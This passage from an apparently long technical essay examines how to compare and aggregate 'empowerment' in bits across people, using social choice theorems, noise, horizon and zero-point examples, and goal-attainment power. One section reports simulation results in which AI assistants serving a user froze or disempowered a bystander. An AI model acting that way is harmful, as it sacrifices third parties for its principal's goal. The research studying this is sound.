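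The restriction to positive values is a serious problem for empowerment, which can be exactly zero. Weymark and Tsui (1997), in *Social welfare orderings for ratio-scale measurable utilities*, proved that once zeros are allowed, no continuous ranking satisfies strong Pareto and stays the same when each person's values are rescaled separately. For example, the product ranks (0.1, 9) level with (0.225, 4), since both come to 0.9. It also ranks (0.01, 9) level with (0.0225, 4), and the tie persists as Ana's values shrink towards zero in the same proportion. By continuity, (0, 9) must then be level with (0, 4). But strong Pareto requires (0, 9) to be better, because Ben has more and Ana has no less.

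If we require only weak Pareto instead of strong Pareto, the product is still allowed, but it treats all situations in which anyone has zero as equally good. The sum of logs is undefined in those situations because the logarithm diverges at zero. If values can also be negative, the only rankings still allowed under weak Pareto follow a single person's values and ignore everyone else's. Nebel (2023) found a simpler proof of this result in *Strong dictatorship via ratio-scale measurable utilities*. Bits are never negative, but changes in bits relative to a status quo can be.

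The remaining theorems need at least three people and one further condition, independence of the unconcerned. It means that people whose values are the same in both situations have no effect on how the two rank. Given that, anonymity and strong Pareto, Blackorby and Bossert list these results:

- If any common increasing change is permissible, only leximin is left. This requires a weak equity condition, which excludes the rule that gives absolute priority to the best off.
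- If common shifts and common rescalings are both permissible, continuity leaves only the sum. With the equity condition in place of continuity, leximin is also possible.
- If only common shifts are permissible, continuity leaves the exponential rules, with the sum as the limiting case in which ξ is zero.
- If only common rescalings are permissible, continuity leaves the power rules, again including the sum.

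For the last two, d'Aspremont and Gevers refer to work by Blackorby and Donaldson from 1980 and 1982. In their result for exponential rules, Blackorby and Bossert include only rules that are neutral or averse to inequality, but the sum of 2^(ξE_i) meets all the same conditions and favours inequality. With ξ = 1, it is the sum of option counts. It can be excluded by adding the Pigou-Dalton principle, which favours transfers from a better-off person to a worse-off one, as long as the transfer does not reverse their positions. Blackorby and Bossert's result for power rules covers all numbers, positive and negative. If every value is positive, the sum of logs and the sum of negative reciprocals also meet the conditions.

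If Ana's and Ben's bits are comparable, only the base of the logarithm can still be changed, and changing it multiplies both their values by the same factor. Every rule in the table then passes the test except Heitzig and Potham's exponential rule. This seems to count against their rule, unless the test itself is at fault.

### A change of unit or a change in the world

Sen pointed out in 1977 that the invariance test does not distinguish a change of unit from a change in the amounts measured. If everyone's numbers double, either the unit has halved or everyone has twice as much. Invariance requires the same ranking in both cases, even though the amounts are unchanged only in the first.

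Morreau and Weymark (2016), in *Measurement Scales and Welfarist Social Choice*, illustrate this with a rule that has a minimum acceptable level of 25. If everyone reaches it in both situations, the rule compares totals, and otherwise it compares the lowest values. In one situation two people have 40 and 70, and in the other they have 50 each, so the first is better by 110 to 100. Then everyone's welfare halves, and the values become 20 and 35 against 25 each. One person is now below the minimum, so the equal situation is better. If the unit of measurement then halves too, the numbers return to their original values. A rule that uses only the numbers must again rank the unequal situation higher, although only the unit has changed since it ranked the equal one higher.

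Morreau and Weymark solve this by attaching a scale to every list of numbers. In the new unit the minimum acceptable level is 50, so the equal situation still ranks higher. Invariance still applies when the numbers and the scale change together, as they do when only the unit changes, but it no longer restricts how a rule responds to real gains and losses. The uniqueness theorems therefore lose most of their force. Morreau and Weymark show that one can choose, for one scale, any ranking that meets the other conditions, and invariance then only translates that ranking to the other scales.

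In *Ethics without numbers*, Nebel (2023) goes further and removes numbers from the theory. A ranking then applies directly to amounts of well-being, just as a law of physics applies to masses rather than to figures in kilograms. The exponential rule needs a particular amount as a reference, which can be 1/ξ bits, and uses the ratio of each person's empowerment to that amount. Changing the unit rescales both amounts equally, so the ranking stays the same, but a real fall in empowerment can change it. With ξ = 1, if everyone in the usual pair kept only a quarter of their bits, the rule would put (0.25, 2.25) ahead of (0.75, 1), reversing its ranking of the original amounts. Nebel does not regard this as meaningless. The law of radioactive decay also contains a characteristic time, yet the unit of duration is still arbitrary.

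The same move works even if the scale only orders amounts. Suppose a rule first counts how many people have more than 2 bits and uses leximin only to break ties. It ranks (1, 9) above (1.5, 1.6), while leximin ranks them the other way. The rule only compares which amounts are larger, and it gives the same rankings if we measure in option counts and convert the threshold to 4 options. Nebel compares a similar rule to a collector who accepts only rocks above a certain hardness. The collector can do this without assuming that hardness is more than an ordering.

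Nebel considers the following reply but rejects it. Doubling every amount of well-being preserves all the relations between amounts, because larger amounts are still larger and sums still add up. Such a mapping is called an automorphism. If people can detect only relations, they could never discover whether everyone was twice as well off as they had thought, so a ranking that depended on the answer would be unknowable. A bolder version of the reply is that there is no difference to discover. On either version, a ranking should not change under an automorphism, and all the usual invariance conditions follow.

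Nebel answers that the correct ranking may be partly unknowable, and that people can have reasons to think one situation better than another before they know exactly how well off everyone is. Physicists who dismiss a universal doubling of mass as undetectable rely on laws they already know, but the laws of social evaluation are what is in dispute. Nebel concedes that rankings without special amounts are simpler and that this is a reason to prefer them, other things being equal.

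For empowerment, the reply is weaker than it is for well-being, because a doubling is detectable. Someone who goes from 3 bits to 6 goes from 8 outcomes to 64, and an observer can count them. The two ways of joining channels show this more formally. Two channels of zero bits, offered as alternatives, make a channel of 1 bit. If every figure doubled, the two channels would still have zero bits, but the combination would need to have 2. So neither doubling nor any other rescaling preserves all the relations between channels. One bit is a natural unit, equal to full control over a single choice between two outcomes. A designer can state ξ in terms of it without making the measurement arbitrary, though the value of ξ remains a moral choice.

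This defence applies to empowerment as a physical quantity, but not to how much a bit matters to a person, which has no comparable natural unit. It also does not protect against errors in the model used to calculate the bits. If a designer might have overstated Ben's empowerment by some unknown factor, the tripling example is still a good reason to distrust the sum, because the error could change the verdict.

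## Does one person's bit equal another's?

Two people's empowerment figures may not be comparable, even though both are in bits by definition. Suppose two people count their books, and one counts each volume of an encyclopaedia while the other counts the whole set as one book. Both totals are in books, but the person with the larger total may own fewer.

Empowerment figures depend on decisions about what counts as a different outcome and how far ahead to look. *Thermodynamic Limits of Physical Intelligence* (2026), which studies how much control a physical system gets for its energy, therefore defines capacity relative to a horizon and a "resolution convention". If a designer applies different conventions to two people, or if one convention affects them differently, they may have different amounts of power even when their empowerment figures are equal.

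### How finely the model separates outcomes

Many outcomes, such as the temperature of a room, vary continuously. If Ana could set the temperature exactly and a perfect thermometer recorded it, her choice could carry infinitely many digits. Her capacity would be infinite, as Salge and colleagues explain, so a designer has to assume some noise. In the standard model, the Gaussian channel, the outcome is the person's action plus bell-shaped noise, and there is a limit on the average strength of the actions. Let SNR, the signal-to-noise ratio, be the variance that the actions produce divided by the variance of the noise. For one dimension,

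C = ½ log₂(1 + SNR).

Suppose the designer now halves the typical size of the noise. Its variance falls to a quarter, so the SNR quadruples.

| SNR before | Bits before | Bits after | Difference | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 4.98 | 5.98 | 1.00 | 1.20 |
| 15 | 2.00 | 2.97 | 0.97 | 1.48 |
| 1 | 0.50 | 1.16 | 0.66 | 2.32 |
| 0.01 | 0.007 | 0.028 | 0.02 | 3.94 |

When the signal is strong, the 1 in the formula hardly matters, and quadrupling the SNR adds ½ log₂ 4 = 1 bit. When the signal is weak, capacity is almost proportional to the SNR, so quadrupling the SNR nearly quadruples capacity. A finer resolution therefore acts like a shift for people with a lot of control and like a rescaling for people with very little.

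This can change which situation has the higher total. Suppose that in one situation Ana has an SNR of 1 and Ben has 15, which gives them 0.5 and 2 bits. In another, both have an SNR of 4.5, or 1.23 bits each. The unequal situation has the higher total, 2.50 against 2.46. Halving the noise amplitude for both people quadruples each SNR and changes the totals to 4.13 and 4.25, so the equal situation now has the higher total, although only the model has changed. At a very coarse resolution, the sum of bits ranks these situations by the sum of their SNRs (16 against 9), and at a very fine resolution by the product (15 against 20.25).

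A finer resolution can also change who has more. Suppose Ana controls one quantity with an SNR of 15, while Ben divides his effort between two quantities and has an SNR of 2 for each. She has 2 bits and he has 1.58. If the noise amplitude halves, she has 2.97 and he has 3.17, so leximin would give priority to Ana. Salge and colleagues describe the same reversal for a simulated pendulum with a motor. With a weak motor, empowerment depended only on the dimension that responded best. A stronger motor, which raises the SNR as less noise does, made the other dimension count too, and some positions overtook others in empowerment.

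In one case, the resolution does not affect the ranking. *C-STEP* (2026), a paper on training mobile robots, considers agents whose actions have deterministic results, to which the modeller adds a little noise. Their capacity is the entropy of the results minus a term that depends only on the noise. That term is the same in every state, so it does not change which state has the most empowerment.

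The derivation covers a single dimension. If a person controls several, halving a small amount of noise adds one bit per dimension, so someone who controls three gains 3 bits and someone who controls one gains 1. These unequal gains don't change which of two situations has the larger total, provided each person controls the same number of dimensions in both. But if an assistant gives Ana control of a new dimension, each further halving of the noise adds one more bit to the total with the new control than to the total without it. At a fine enough resolution, her new control therefore outweighs any fixed loss to Ben.

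A designer can sort continuous outcomes into bins instead of adding noise. Salge and colleagues give an example in which the model rounds positions on a line to the nearest whole number and an agent can move by 0.2. From 1.5, the agent can end up in bin 1 or bin 2, so it has 1 bit. From 1.0, it cannot leave bin 1, so it has 0 bits. Two people in these positions would have the same abilities. Salge and colleagues regard the difference as an artefact unless the bins match what the agent can sense. They also advise against fitting separate bins to each state, because the values would no longer be comparable. The same advice makes sense for people, but the example shows that shared bins are not enough to make their values comparable.

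### How far ahead the model looks

With a horizon of one step, an agent in a small room can have the same empowerment as one in an open field, because neither can get far enough for the walls to matter. Longer horizons separate the two, and they can also reverse which of two people has more empowerment. For example, Ana stands in the middle of a closed room of three squares by three, and Ben stands in a long corridor one square wide. After one step, she can be on any of 5 squares and he can be on any of 3. After two steps, she can be on any of 9 and he can be on any of 5. Her total stays at 9 while his grows by 2 with each step, so they are equal at four steps and his is higher after that. A designer using leximin would help Ben first if the horizon were three steps, and Ana first if it were five.

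Very long horizons can remove differences between people. Salge and colleagues imagine a 10 × 10 maze and a horizon of 100 steps, long enough to reach every square from every other. Everyone then has log₂ 100 = 6.64 bits, wherever they stand. A longer horizon does not increase the empowerment of someone whose actions always have the same result. *Empowerment for Continuous Agent-Environment Systems* (Jung, Polani and Stone, 2012) gives a small example in which such a state has an effective number of options of 1 at every horizon.

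Ruiz-Serra and colleagues constructed a case in which the horizon and the choice of what to record both make a large difference. A person has four possible goals, each to enter a particular room. There is also a board with seven switches. A robot decides whether the switches work and the doors stay shut, or the doors work and the switches are frozen.

Ruiz-Serra and colleagues count whole paths through the time window. With the board, the person can flip one of seven switches or wait at each step, which gives 8³ = 512 paths in three steps, or 9 bits. With the doors, the person can enter any of the four rooms at any of the three steps and then stay there, or wait throughout, which gives 4 × 3 + 1 = 13 paths, or 3.70 bits. The board gives more than twice as many bits, but the person can reach any of the four goals in a single step with the doors and none of them with the board.

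For m switches, N goals and T steps, the formulas are T log₂(m + 1) for the board and log₂(NT + 1) for the doors. (N here is not the effective number of options.) The table also gives values for the older definition of empowerment, which counts only the final state.

| Steps | Board, paths | Doors, paths | Board, end states | Doors, end states |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 bits | 2.32 bits | 3 bits | 2.32 bits |
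| 3 | 9 bits | 3.70 bits | 6 bits | 2.32 bits |
| 6 | 18 bits | 4.64 bits | 6.99 bits | 2.32 bits |

Doubling the horizon from three steps to six doubles the board's figure for paths but adds less than a bit to the doors' figure. If Ana had the board and Ben the doors, no common shift or rescaling could convert one pair of figures into the other. Counting end states instead of paths limits the problem by capping the board at 7 bits, since seven switches have only 128 patterns. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues prove that the board has the higher capacity whenever there are more switches than goals, and that its lead grows without bound as one adds switches or steps.

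### How often more bits means less success

The board is worthless only for those four goals. Someone who wanted to send a coded message with the switches might prefer it to the doors. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues accept that a different list of goals would give different numbers. They also designed the example to separate influence from success, so we can't use it to estimate how often the two diverge.

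Ruiz-Serra and colleagues looked at more ordinary cases by simulating 1,000 random environments of 50 states each. In every state, the person had eight actions that led to five outcomes with random probabilities. Each outcome was also a possible goal, and the person always chose the action most likely to achieve their goal. The researchers compared three scores: capacity, "goal revelation" (how much an observer could learn about the person's goal from what happens), and a score that rises with goal-attainment power.

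Capacity and the attainment-based score had an average rank correlation (Kendall's τ) of 0.58 within an environment, so they put about 79% of pairs of states in the same order. Capacity and goal revelation had a correlation of 0.75 and picked the same best state in 57.8% of environments. Goal revelation and the attainment-based score did so in 41.8%. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues liken this to a coin flip, which slightly understates the agreement, since two random picks from 50 states would match only 2% of the time.

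Each state in the simulation is a table of probabilities, so a pair of states could also describe two people. On that reading, the person with more bits has less goal-attainment power in about one pair out of five. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues point out that these conditions favour capacity, because every outcome is a possible goal and no influence is wasted. Both people also have the same number of actions and a horizon of one step. The correlation between capacity and goal revelation was lower in larger environments, falling from 0.86 with three outcomes and four actions to 0.70 with eight outcomes and twelve actions.

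Goal-attainment power might therefore seem a better basis for comparing people. Heitzig and Potham note that it is calculated from the chances of reaching each goal, which lie between 0 and 1. Utilities have no such range, so one person's could be unbounded and dominate everyone else's. A 60% chance of reaching a goal is the same chance for Ana as for Ben.

But the measure adds up these chances over a list of goals that someone has to write. Suppose we replace each of Ben's goals in the model with two versions, such as reaching a town by the morning train or by the evening train, and he can achieve either as reliably as the original. His total doubles, so he gains one bit, though his life hasn't changed. Heitzig and Potham warn that the level of detail and the choice of goals could lead to "wishful thinking".

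### Bodies, senses and skills

Some differences in people's figures reflect real differences in influence. Shah, Polani and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Agent Empowerment and Emergence of Complex Behavior in Groups*, simulated two pendulums joined at their tips by an elastic cord. Each had its own motor and acted to maximise its own empowerment. If one motor was much stronger, its pendulum tended to swing upright and stay there, while the cord held the other back. If the motors were similar, both pendulums could get upright. When one pendulum maximised the other's empowerment instead of its own, the other could get upright with a motor that would otherwise have been too weak. A comparison of bits ought to reflect such differences in strength, especially if it is meant to protect the weaker party.

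A person's empowerment in bits also depends on assumptions about other people's behaviour. Shah and colleagues give each agent a sensor and a level of noise, and treat the other agents' actions as additional noise. If Ben's actions produce a variance of 15 and the background noise has a variance of 1, he has 2 bits. If Ana's behaviour is assumed to add unpredictable noise with a variance of 4, his signal-to-noise ratio falls to 3 and he has 1 bit. If Ben is assumed to be able to predict her actions and allow for them, he has 2 bits again.

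A person's perception also affects their empowerment if the model counts only the effects they can sense. Klyubin and colleagues showed this with agents on a grid with a box in the middle. An agent that could push the box and perceive it had more empowerment near the box. An agent that could push it but not perceive it had the same empowerment everywhere, as if there were no box, although its pushes moved the box just as far. If the box was fixed, perceiving it did not change the agent's empowerment.

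On this definition, a blind person has fewer bits than a sighted person whose actions have the same effects. If the model counts states of the world instead, the two are equal. Both answers have some merit, since people who cannot tell what they have done will find it hard to correct mistakes, but a donation can change lives that the donor never sees. The limit on what a person senses need not be physical. *Changing the Environment Based on Empowerment as Intrinsic Motivation* (2014) points out that an agent may choose to use only part of its sensor input when calculating empowerment. A designer makes a similar choice on people's behalf by recording one person's location but another's location and possessions.

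Differences in knowledge raise the same problem. Suppose a lamp's switch is equally likely to be wired normally or in reverse, and Ana knows which but Ben does not. The switch fully controls the lamp under either wiring, so a model that uses the actual state of the world gives each of them 1 bit. A model that averages over everything Ben thinks possible gives him 0 bits, because "up" is as likely to turn the lamp off as on. Salge and colleagues report the general result that an agent's empowerment calculated without knowledge of the state is never higher than its average empowerment over known states. The gap can close if Ben has two steps and can react to what he sees, because he can try the switch once and then set the lamp as he likes.

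Capacity also doesn't reflect how well people choose. Heitzig and Potham's measure does, and their analysis of menus shows how much this can matter. Suppose that when Ana wants an item from a menu, she is 101 times as likely to pick it as any particular other item, while Ben is 21 times as likely. From a menu of k items, Ana gets what she wants with probability 101/(100 + k), and Ben with probability 21/(20 + k). If ζ, the parameter that rewards reliability, is 2 and we ignore delays, each person's goal-attainment power is log₂(k × p²), where p is their probability of getting what they want.

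| | 20 items | 100 items |
|---|---|---|
| Empowerment, both people | 4.32 bits | 6.64 bits |
| Ana's goal-attainment power | 3.82 bits | 4.67 bits |
| Ben's goal-attainment power | 2.46 bits | 1.61 bits |

The longer menu adds 2.32 bits to each person's empowerment, but it raises Ana's goal-attainment power by 0.85 bits and lowers Ben's by the same amount. Heitzig and Potham show that the best menu for a person like this has about (e^β − 1)/(ζ − 1) items, which is 100 for Ana (e^β = 101) and 20 for Ben (e^β = 21). If power includes the ability to get what one wants, the extra bits of empowerment are not equal gains. But to measure goal-attainment power, a designer needs to know how error-prone each person is, and a mistake about Ben would distort only his figure.

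### Dividing by each person's maximum

A designer could try to avoid these problems by dividing each person's bits by the most that person could have, so that everyone's score runs from 0 to 1. If Ana could have at most 3 bits and Ben at most 15, the usual pair of situations changes from (1, 9) and (3, 4) to (0.33, 0.60) and (1.00, 0.27).

| Rule | Bits: (1, 9) and (3, 4) | Fractions: (0.33, 0.60) and (1.00, 0.27) |
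|---|---|---|
| Sum | 10 > 7 | 0.93 < 1.27 |
| Nash product | 9 < 12 | 0.20 < 0.27 |
| Leximin (lowest value) | 1 < 3 | 0.33 > 0.27 |

Dividing each person's bits by that person's maximum reverses the ranking under both the sum and leximin. The ranking under the product stays the same because the division reduces both products by a factor of 45.

Whether the division is an improvement depends on why the maxima differ. If Ben's is higher only because the designer mapped his home in more detail, his extra bits are an artefact and the case for removing them is good. If Ana's is lower because of a disability, division hides the disadvantage. At 3 bits out of 3 she counts as fully empowered, so leximin gives priority to Ben, who has twice as many effective options. To tell these cases apart, the designer must already know a good deal about how the two people compare.

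Dividing a person's bits by their maximum also corrects only errors that multiply the bits, not errors that add to them. Halving a small amount of noise adds one bit to both the actual figure and the maximum, so 2 bits out of 4 becomes 3 out of 5, and the person's score rises from 0.5 to 0.6.

The maximum is hard to determine because it depends on which possibilities the designer includes. Suppose an operation would let Ana have up to 12 bits, but nobody intends to pay for it. Counting this operation lowers her fractions to 0.08 and 0.25. That reverses both rankings, so the sum again ranks (1, 9) first, by 0.68 to 0.52, and leximin again ranks (3, 4) first.

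### Adding two people's bits in an experiment

Yang and colleagues avoided most of these difficulties by simulating two similar people. In their simulation suite, Disempower-Grid, the user and the bystander move around the same grid, have the same possible moves and are rewarded for reaching their own goals. The horizon is three steps for both. To estimate a person's empowerment, the program tries each possible first move many times, lets everyone move at random for the other two steps and records where the person ends up. It then calculates the mutual information between the first move and the final position, with every first move treated as equally likely.

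This estimate is narrower than capacity. It gives no credit for a plan that needs two or three deliberate moves, and it assumes that the other person moves at random. The highest and lowest rates of disempowerment reported earlier both came from assistants that could freeze the bystander for three steps at a time. The assistant with the 96% rate inferred the user's goal, and the one with the 27% rate maximised the user's empowerment. Yang and colleagues suspect that the second rate was lower because that assistant's estimate already assumed random movement by the bystander, which gave it less reason to prevent that movement.

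In the experiment where the assistant maximised the sum of both people's bits, a person had to collect a key before entering the goal. Maximising the sum raised the bystander's empowerment in about half of the cases where serving only the user had reduced it, and the user's reward fell. The bystander's reward rose, which suggests that bits had some connection with reaching goals, at least on these small grids.

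Both people had the same body, senses, horizon and estimator, so their bits were comparable by design, and this did not test whether one person's bit equals another's. Giving their bits equal weight was a further choice.

A test would need a user and a bystander with different abilities. One could give the user more kinds of movement or a better view of the grid, then measure how many more goals each person reaches per bit gained. If the user reached far fewer additional goals per extra bit than the bystander, adding their bits together would overstate what the user stood to lose.

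## Does zero bits mean that a person has no power?

The sum of logs does not require Ana's bit to equal Ben's, but its ranking depends on where the scale starts. The rule therefore makes sense only if zero bits means no power for both Ana and Ben.

### What zero capacity means

Empowerment is zero exactly when every action open to a person leads to the same probabilities of later states. If two actions lead to even slightly different probabilities, an observer can learn from the results a little about which one the person chose, so empowerment is above zero. For example, a switch that turns a lamp on 51% of the time in one position and 49% in the other gives about 0.0003 bits.

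Zero bits is a natural zero for the link between actions and measured outcomes, but people can score zero for very different reasons.

*To Throw a Stone with Six Birds* (2026) defines agency by the difference that an agent's choices make. It includes a model with only one available action, as a safeguard against mistaking changes in the state for control over it. The state keeps changing in this model, but empowerment is 0 at every horizon because there is nothing to choose.

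Death also gives zero bits. *The Conditions of Physical Embodiment Enable Generalization and Care* (2025) points out that every action from a terminal state leads to the same state. Someone fast asleep may have the same figure over the next hour as someone who has died. Over ten hours their figures differ, because the sleeper will wake up and act.

If the model records only which room people are in, a prisoner locked in one cell for life has zero bits, however long the horizon. The prisoner has more if the model also records their position in the cell or the letters they send. *Changing the Environment Based on Empowerment as Intrinsic Motivation* notes that empowerment calculated from location sensors measures only an agent's influence on its future location. By that measure, a paralysed person who runs a company by speaking has zero bits.

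Sensors can also miss an effect by coincidence. *Why collective behaviours self-organize to criticality* analyses a lattice of sites that each point up or down and can flip. If a site's neighbours are not evenly split between up and down, flipping reverses what the site senses, so it has 1 bit of empowerment. If they are evenly split, flipping doesn't change what the site senses, so it has 0 bits, even though flipping changes its direction.

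Zero bits is therefore good evidence of powerlessness only if the model records the outcomes that matter and looks far enough ahead.

### Is everyone without a choice equally unfree?

Even when the zero is accurate, it treats all forced outcomes alike. Economists who study freedom of choice have debated whether this is right. Pattanaik and Xu (1990), in *On Ranking Opportunity Sets in Terms of Freedom of Choice*, proved that three axioms leave only one way to rank sets of options, which is to count them:

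- All situations with a single option offer equal freedom, whatever the option is.
- Two options offer more freedom than either of them alone.
- Adding the same new option to two sets does not change which of them offers more freedom.

Suppose Ana can travel only by train and Ben only by bus. With one option each, they are equally free. If both also get a bicycle, they remain equally free, so train and bicycle together give as much freedom as bus and bicycle. Repeating such steps shows that all pairs give equal freedom, then all sets of three, and so on. By the second axiom, pairs give more freedom than single options.

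When each action has only one possible result, empowerment is the logarithm of the number of outcomes a person can reach, so it also ranks sets of outcomes by size. The axiom about single options then means that empowerment is zero whenever only one outcome is available. Someone confined to a comfortable home and someone confined to a cell both have zero bits if staying there is their only option.

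Pattanaik and Xu themselves called counting a "naive principle", and many later writers argued that preferences should matter as well. Puppe and Xu, in *Essential Alternatives and Freedom Rankings*, call an option essential if removing it from a set would reduce freedom. On one interpretation, this means that the option is the best in the set according to some preference that a reasonable person might have. They weaken the axiom about single options, so that two such options offer equal freedom if both would be essential in a set containing the two.

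If no reasonable person would choose the cell over the home, the cell is not essential. Another axiom then implies that confinement to the home offers more freedom than confinement to the cell. On this view, people without a choice are not all equally free, so there is no common zero.

A drawback of this approach is that its comparisons can form a cycle, which no numerical scale can represent. Puppe and Xu compare two sets by how many options from each are essential in the combined set. Suppose that three slow trains and one fast train go to the coast, two buses go to the mountains, and nobody would take a slow train if they could take the fast one. The slow trains offer more freedom than the buses, by 3 to 2, and the buses offer more than the fast train, by 2 to 1. But the fast train offers more than the slow trains, by 1 to 0, because no slow train is essential once the fast train is available.

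Other economists hold that a measure of freedom should not depend on preferences. Using empowerment means accepting this view, since the person has no influence in either the home or the cell and so scores zero bits in both. A designer who thinks the person in the cell is worse off needs another measure to show it.

### Zero bits from purposeful behaviour

Zero effective empowerment is much weaker evidence of powerlessness than zero capacity. It can come from a fixed habit, such as always taking the same door. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues show that anyone who pursues a known goal in a fixed way also has zero effective empowerment.

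They use directed information, a form of mutual information that counts only what passes from actions to later events, and split it into two parts:

total = information about the goal + information that remains once the goal is known.

For someone whose goal and situation together determine every action, the second part is zero. Suppose Ana always goes to whichever of eight concerts she wants to hear. An observer who thinks all eight are equally likely calculates 3 bits, while one who already knows which concert she wants calculates 0 bits, although her behaviour and power are the same in both cases.

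If Ana chose by rolling an eight-sided die, both observers would calculate 3 bits, but she would hear the concert she wanted only one time in eight. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues describe maximising directed information as the opposite of pursuing a goal, because it requires randomness, which pursuing a goal tends to eliminate.

This could have affected the experiments on bystanders. Yang and colleagues define effective empowerment using people's actual behaviour, starting from a state that includes their goals. Their simulated people follow a path-planning algorithm, and if it always picks the same first move from a given state, that move carries no information. The program avoids these zeros because it treats every first move as equally likely, so its figures are closer to a measure of what people could do than the formal definition suggests.

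### Bits without any chance of success

There can also be plenty of information and no success. In the example of the board of seven switches, the outcomes were irrelevant to the person's goals. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues constructed another example, in which people want the outcomes but the outcomes are connected to the wrong actions.

Suppose a machine serves tea or coffee, delivering the requested drink 90% of the time and nothing otherwise. An observer can tell which drink the person wanted if one appears, but learns nothing if none does. When the person is equally likely to want either drink, the result carries 0.9 bits about their goal. If somebody then swaps the connections, so that a request for tea produces coffee and vice versa, an observer who knows about the swap can still infer the goal whenever a drink appears. The information remains 0.9 bits, but the person's chance of getting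 the drink they want falls from 90% to zero.

The same holds for any number of goals if the relabelling moves every goal and, before it, people never achieved one goal while pursuing another. Mutual information depends on how reliably outcomes correspond to actions or goals, not on the outcomes' names. The machine's capacity is also 0.9 bits before and after the swap.

Ruiz-Serra and colleagues credit Reddy, Levine and Dragan with a similar observation in 2022 about interfaces with randomly reassigned keys. Reddy's team rewarded the interface when the user's commands depended predictably on the situation, assuming that people give more erratic commands when the controls make no sense. This remedy would fail for someone who consistently pressed the wrong key.

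A defender of empowerment can reply that the person still has power and lacks only knowledge. The example assumes that people keep acting as before, but anyone who discovers the swap can get tea 90% of the time by asking for coffee. This reply is fair for a drinks machine, which people can easily test. It is less convincing for a control panel with hundreds of scrambled functions, or for a decision that a person makes only once.

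Zero capacity does limit a person's chance of success. If no action affects the outcome, the probability of each outcome does not depend on what the person wants. For N mutually exclusive goals, these probabilities add up to at most 1, so the average chance of success is at most 1 in N. People with zero capacity can therefore get what they want only by luck, though positive capacity does not guarantee that they will get it.

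### Goal-attainment power and its zero

Goal-attainment power starts from success instead. Its basic ingredient is C_g, the chance, discounted for delay, that a person would reach goal g if they had that goal. Heitzig and Potham define C_g step by step:

- If the present state already meets the goal, C_g is 1.
- If events have ended without meeting it, C_g is 0.
- Otherwise, C_g is γ times its expected value at the next step, where γ is a discount factor slightly below 1.

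With γ = 0.99, a goal that the person is certain to reach in three steps has C_g = 0.97. Six axioms leave a whole family of such formulas, and Heitzig and Potham chose the simplest as a pragmatic matter. The person's power is then

I = log₂ Σ_g C_g^ζ,

where the sum covers all possible goals and ζ, which is greater than 1, rewards reliability. With ζ = 2, two goals that the person can reach for certain add up to 2, which is 1 bit. Four goals with a 50% chance each add up to 4 × 0.25 = 1, which is 0 bits.

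The formula takes this form partly because C_g can be zero. Another axiom requires that multiplying every C_g by the same discount not change which of two situations gives the person more power. Sums of positive powers, sums of negative powers (with a minus sign in front) and sums of logs all meet this condition. But C_g = 0 for an unreachable goal, and negative powers and logs of zero are undefined, so only positive powers remain. Adding up logs across people runs into the same problem when someone has zero bits.

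The example of a lamp shows how the zeros of the two measures differ. Suppose a person might want it on or off and sets the switch accordingly. The table uses ζ = 2 and ignores delays. In the third column, neither goal counts as met at the start. In the last column, the lamp is already on, and the goal of having it on counts as met.

| The switch | Empowerment | Goal-attainment power | The same, with the lamp already on |
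|---|---|---|---|
| Always works | 1 bit | 1 bit | 1 bit |
| Works 90% of the time | 0.53 | 0.70 | 0.86 |
| Works about 71% of the time | 0.13 | 0 | 0.58 |
| Works 50% of the time | 0 | −1 | 0.32 |
| Has no effect, and the lamp ends up on | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Does the opposite, without the person knowing | 1 | −∞ | 0 |

In the third column, zero means that the person's chances are worth as much as one guaranteed goal. A person at zero can still have influence, since the switch that works 71% of the time gives 0.13 bits of empowerment. Zero can also occur in a reliable world. Ben, who is 21 times as likely to pick the item he wants from a menu as any particular other item, has zero goal-attainment power with a menu of either one item or 400. The longer menu gives him 8.64 bits of empowerment, but he gets what he wants only 5% of the time.

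Two people without any influence can also have different amounts of goal-attainment power (I), although both have zero empowerment. If the same outcome always occurs, I is 0. If chance picks evenly among k outcomes, I is (1 − ζ) log₂ k, which is −3 bits for eight outcomes and ζ = 2.

Heitzig and Potham use these values to argue for ζ = 2. Someone who can choose among k outcomes has log₂ k bits, which they interpret as a powerful person facing a powerless nature. When the outcome is left to chance, the roles are reversed, so they think the figure should be equally far below zero, which is true only for ζ = 2. They add that ζ = 2 simplifies a formula connecting I to channel capacity and relates I to collision entropy, an existing measure of uncertainty.

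These arguments rest on mathematical neatness, but the axioms allow any ζ above 1. With ζ = 3, leaving eight outcomes to chance would give −6 bits, and the lamp switch would have to work 79% of the time to reach zero. Where zero falls therefore depends partly on how much a designer values reliability.

### Keeping goal-attainment power above zero

To avoid negative values, Heitzig and Potham require the list of goals to have coverage, which means that every possible state meets at least one goal. At least one goal then always has C_g = 1, so the sum is at least 1 and I is at least 0. In the last column of the table, the lamp goals have coverage because the lamp is always either on or off.

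Coverage gives the measure a lower limit, but zero still does not mean that a person has no influence. A lamp that turns on or off by chance now gives 0.32 bits. The reversed switch gives 0, although the person would have full control once they discovered the reversal. Coverage also undermines the symmetry argument for ζ = 2, because that argument depends on negative values that coverage rules out.

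Heitzig and Potham's 2025 paper used a weaker requirement, only that every possible course of events fulfil at least one goal. This keeps I finite but allows it to be negative. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues drop the coverage requirement entirely, because they want to study what people bring about and a goal that is met before anyone acts would make the study trivial. Without coverage, a person who cannot attain any of the goals has a sum of 0 and a power of −∞.

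In a footnote, Heitzig and Potham suggested adding a small constant to the sum, which would help guarantee that their equations have a solution. A constant of 0.001 would turn −∞ into about −10 bits, and a constant of one millionth into about −20 bits. How badly off someone with no attainable goals appears would then depend on a number chosen for mathematical convenience.

A designer often could not add up the logarithms of people's goal-attainment power, because the logarithm of I is defined for only two of the six switches in the third column and four of the six in the last. Heitzig and Potham do not need the logarithm, since their exponential rule accepts negative values.

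### Counting gains from a baseline

The designer could instead give up on a natural zero and measure everyone from a baseline, as Nash's bargaining rule does. Let d_i be the empowerment that person i would have without the AI system. The rule multiplies the gains, E_i − d_i, instead of the totals. If a modelling choice adds a constant to both E_i and d_i, the constant cancels. The same approach works for goal-attainment power even when it is negative, as long as it is finite. For example, if someone's switch used to work 50% of the time and now works 90%, their power has risen from −1 bit to 0.70 bits, a gain of 1.70 bits.

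The choice of baseline can now determine the ranking. The table uses the earlier example of Nash's rule, with Ana's baseline fixed at 0.5 bits and Ben's varied.

| Ben's baseline | Product of gains in (1, 9) | Product of gains in (3, 4) | Better situation |
|---|---|---|---|
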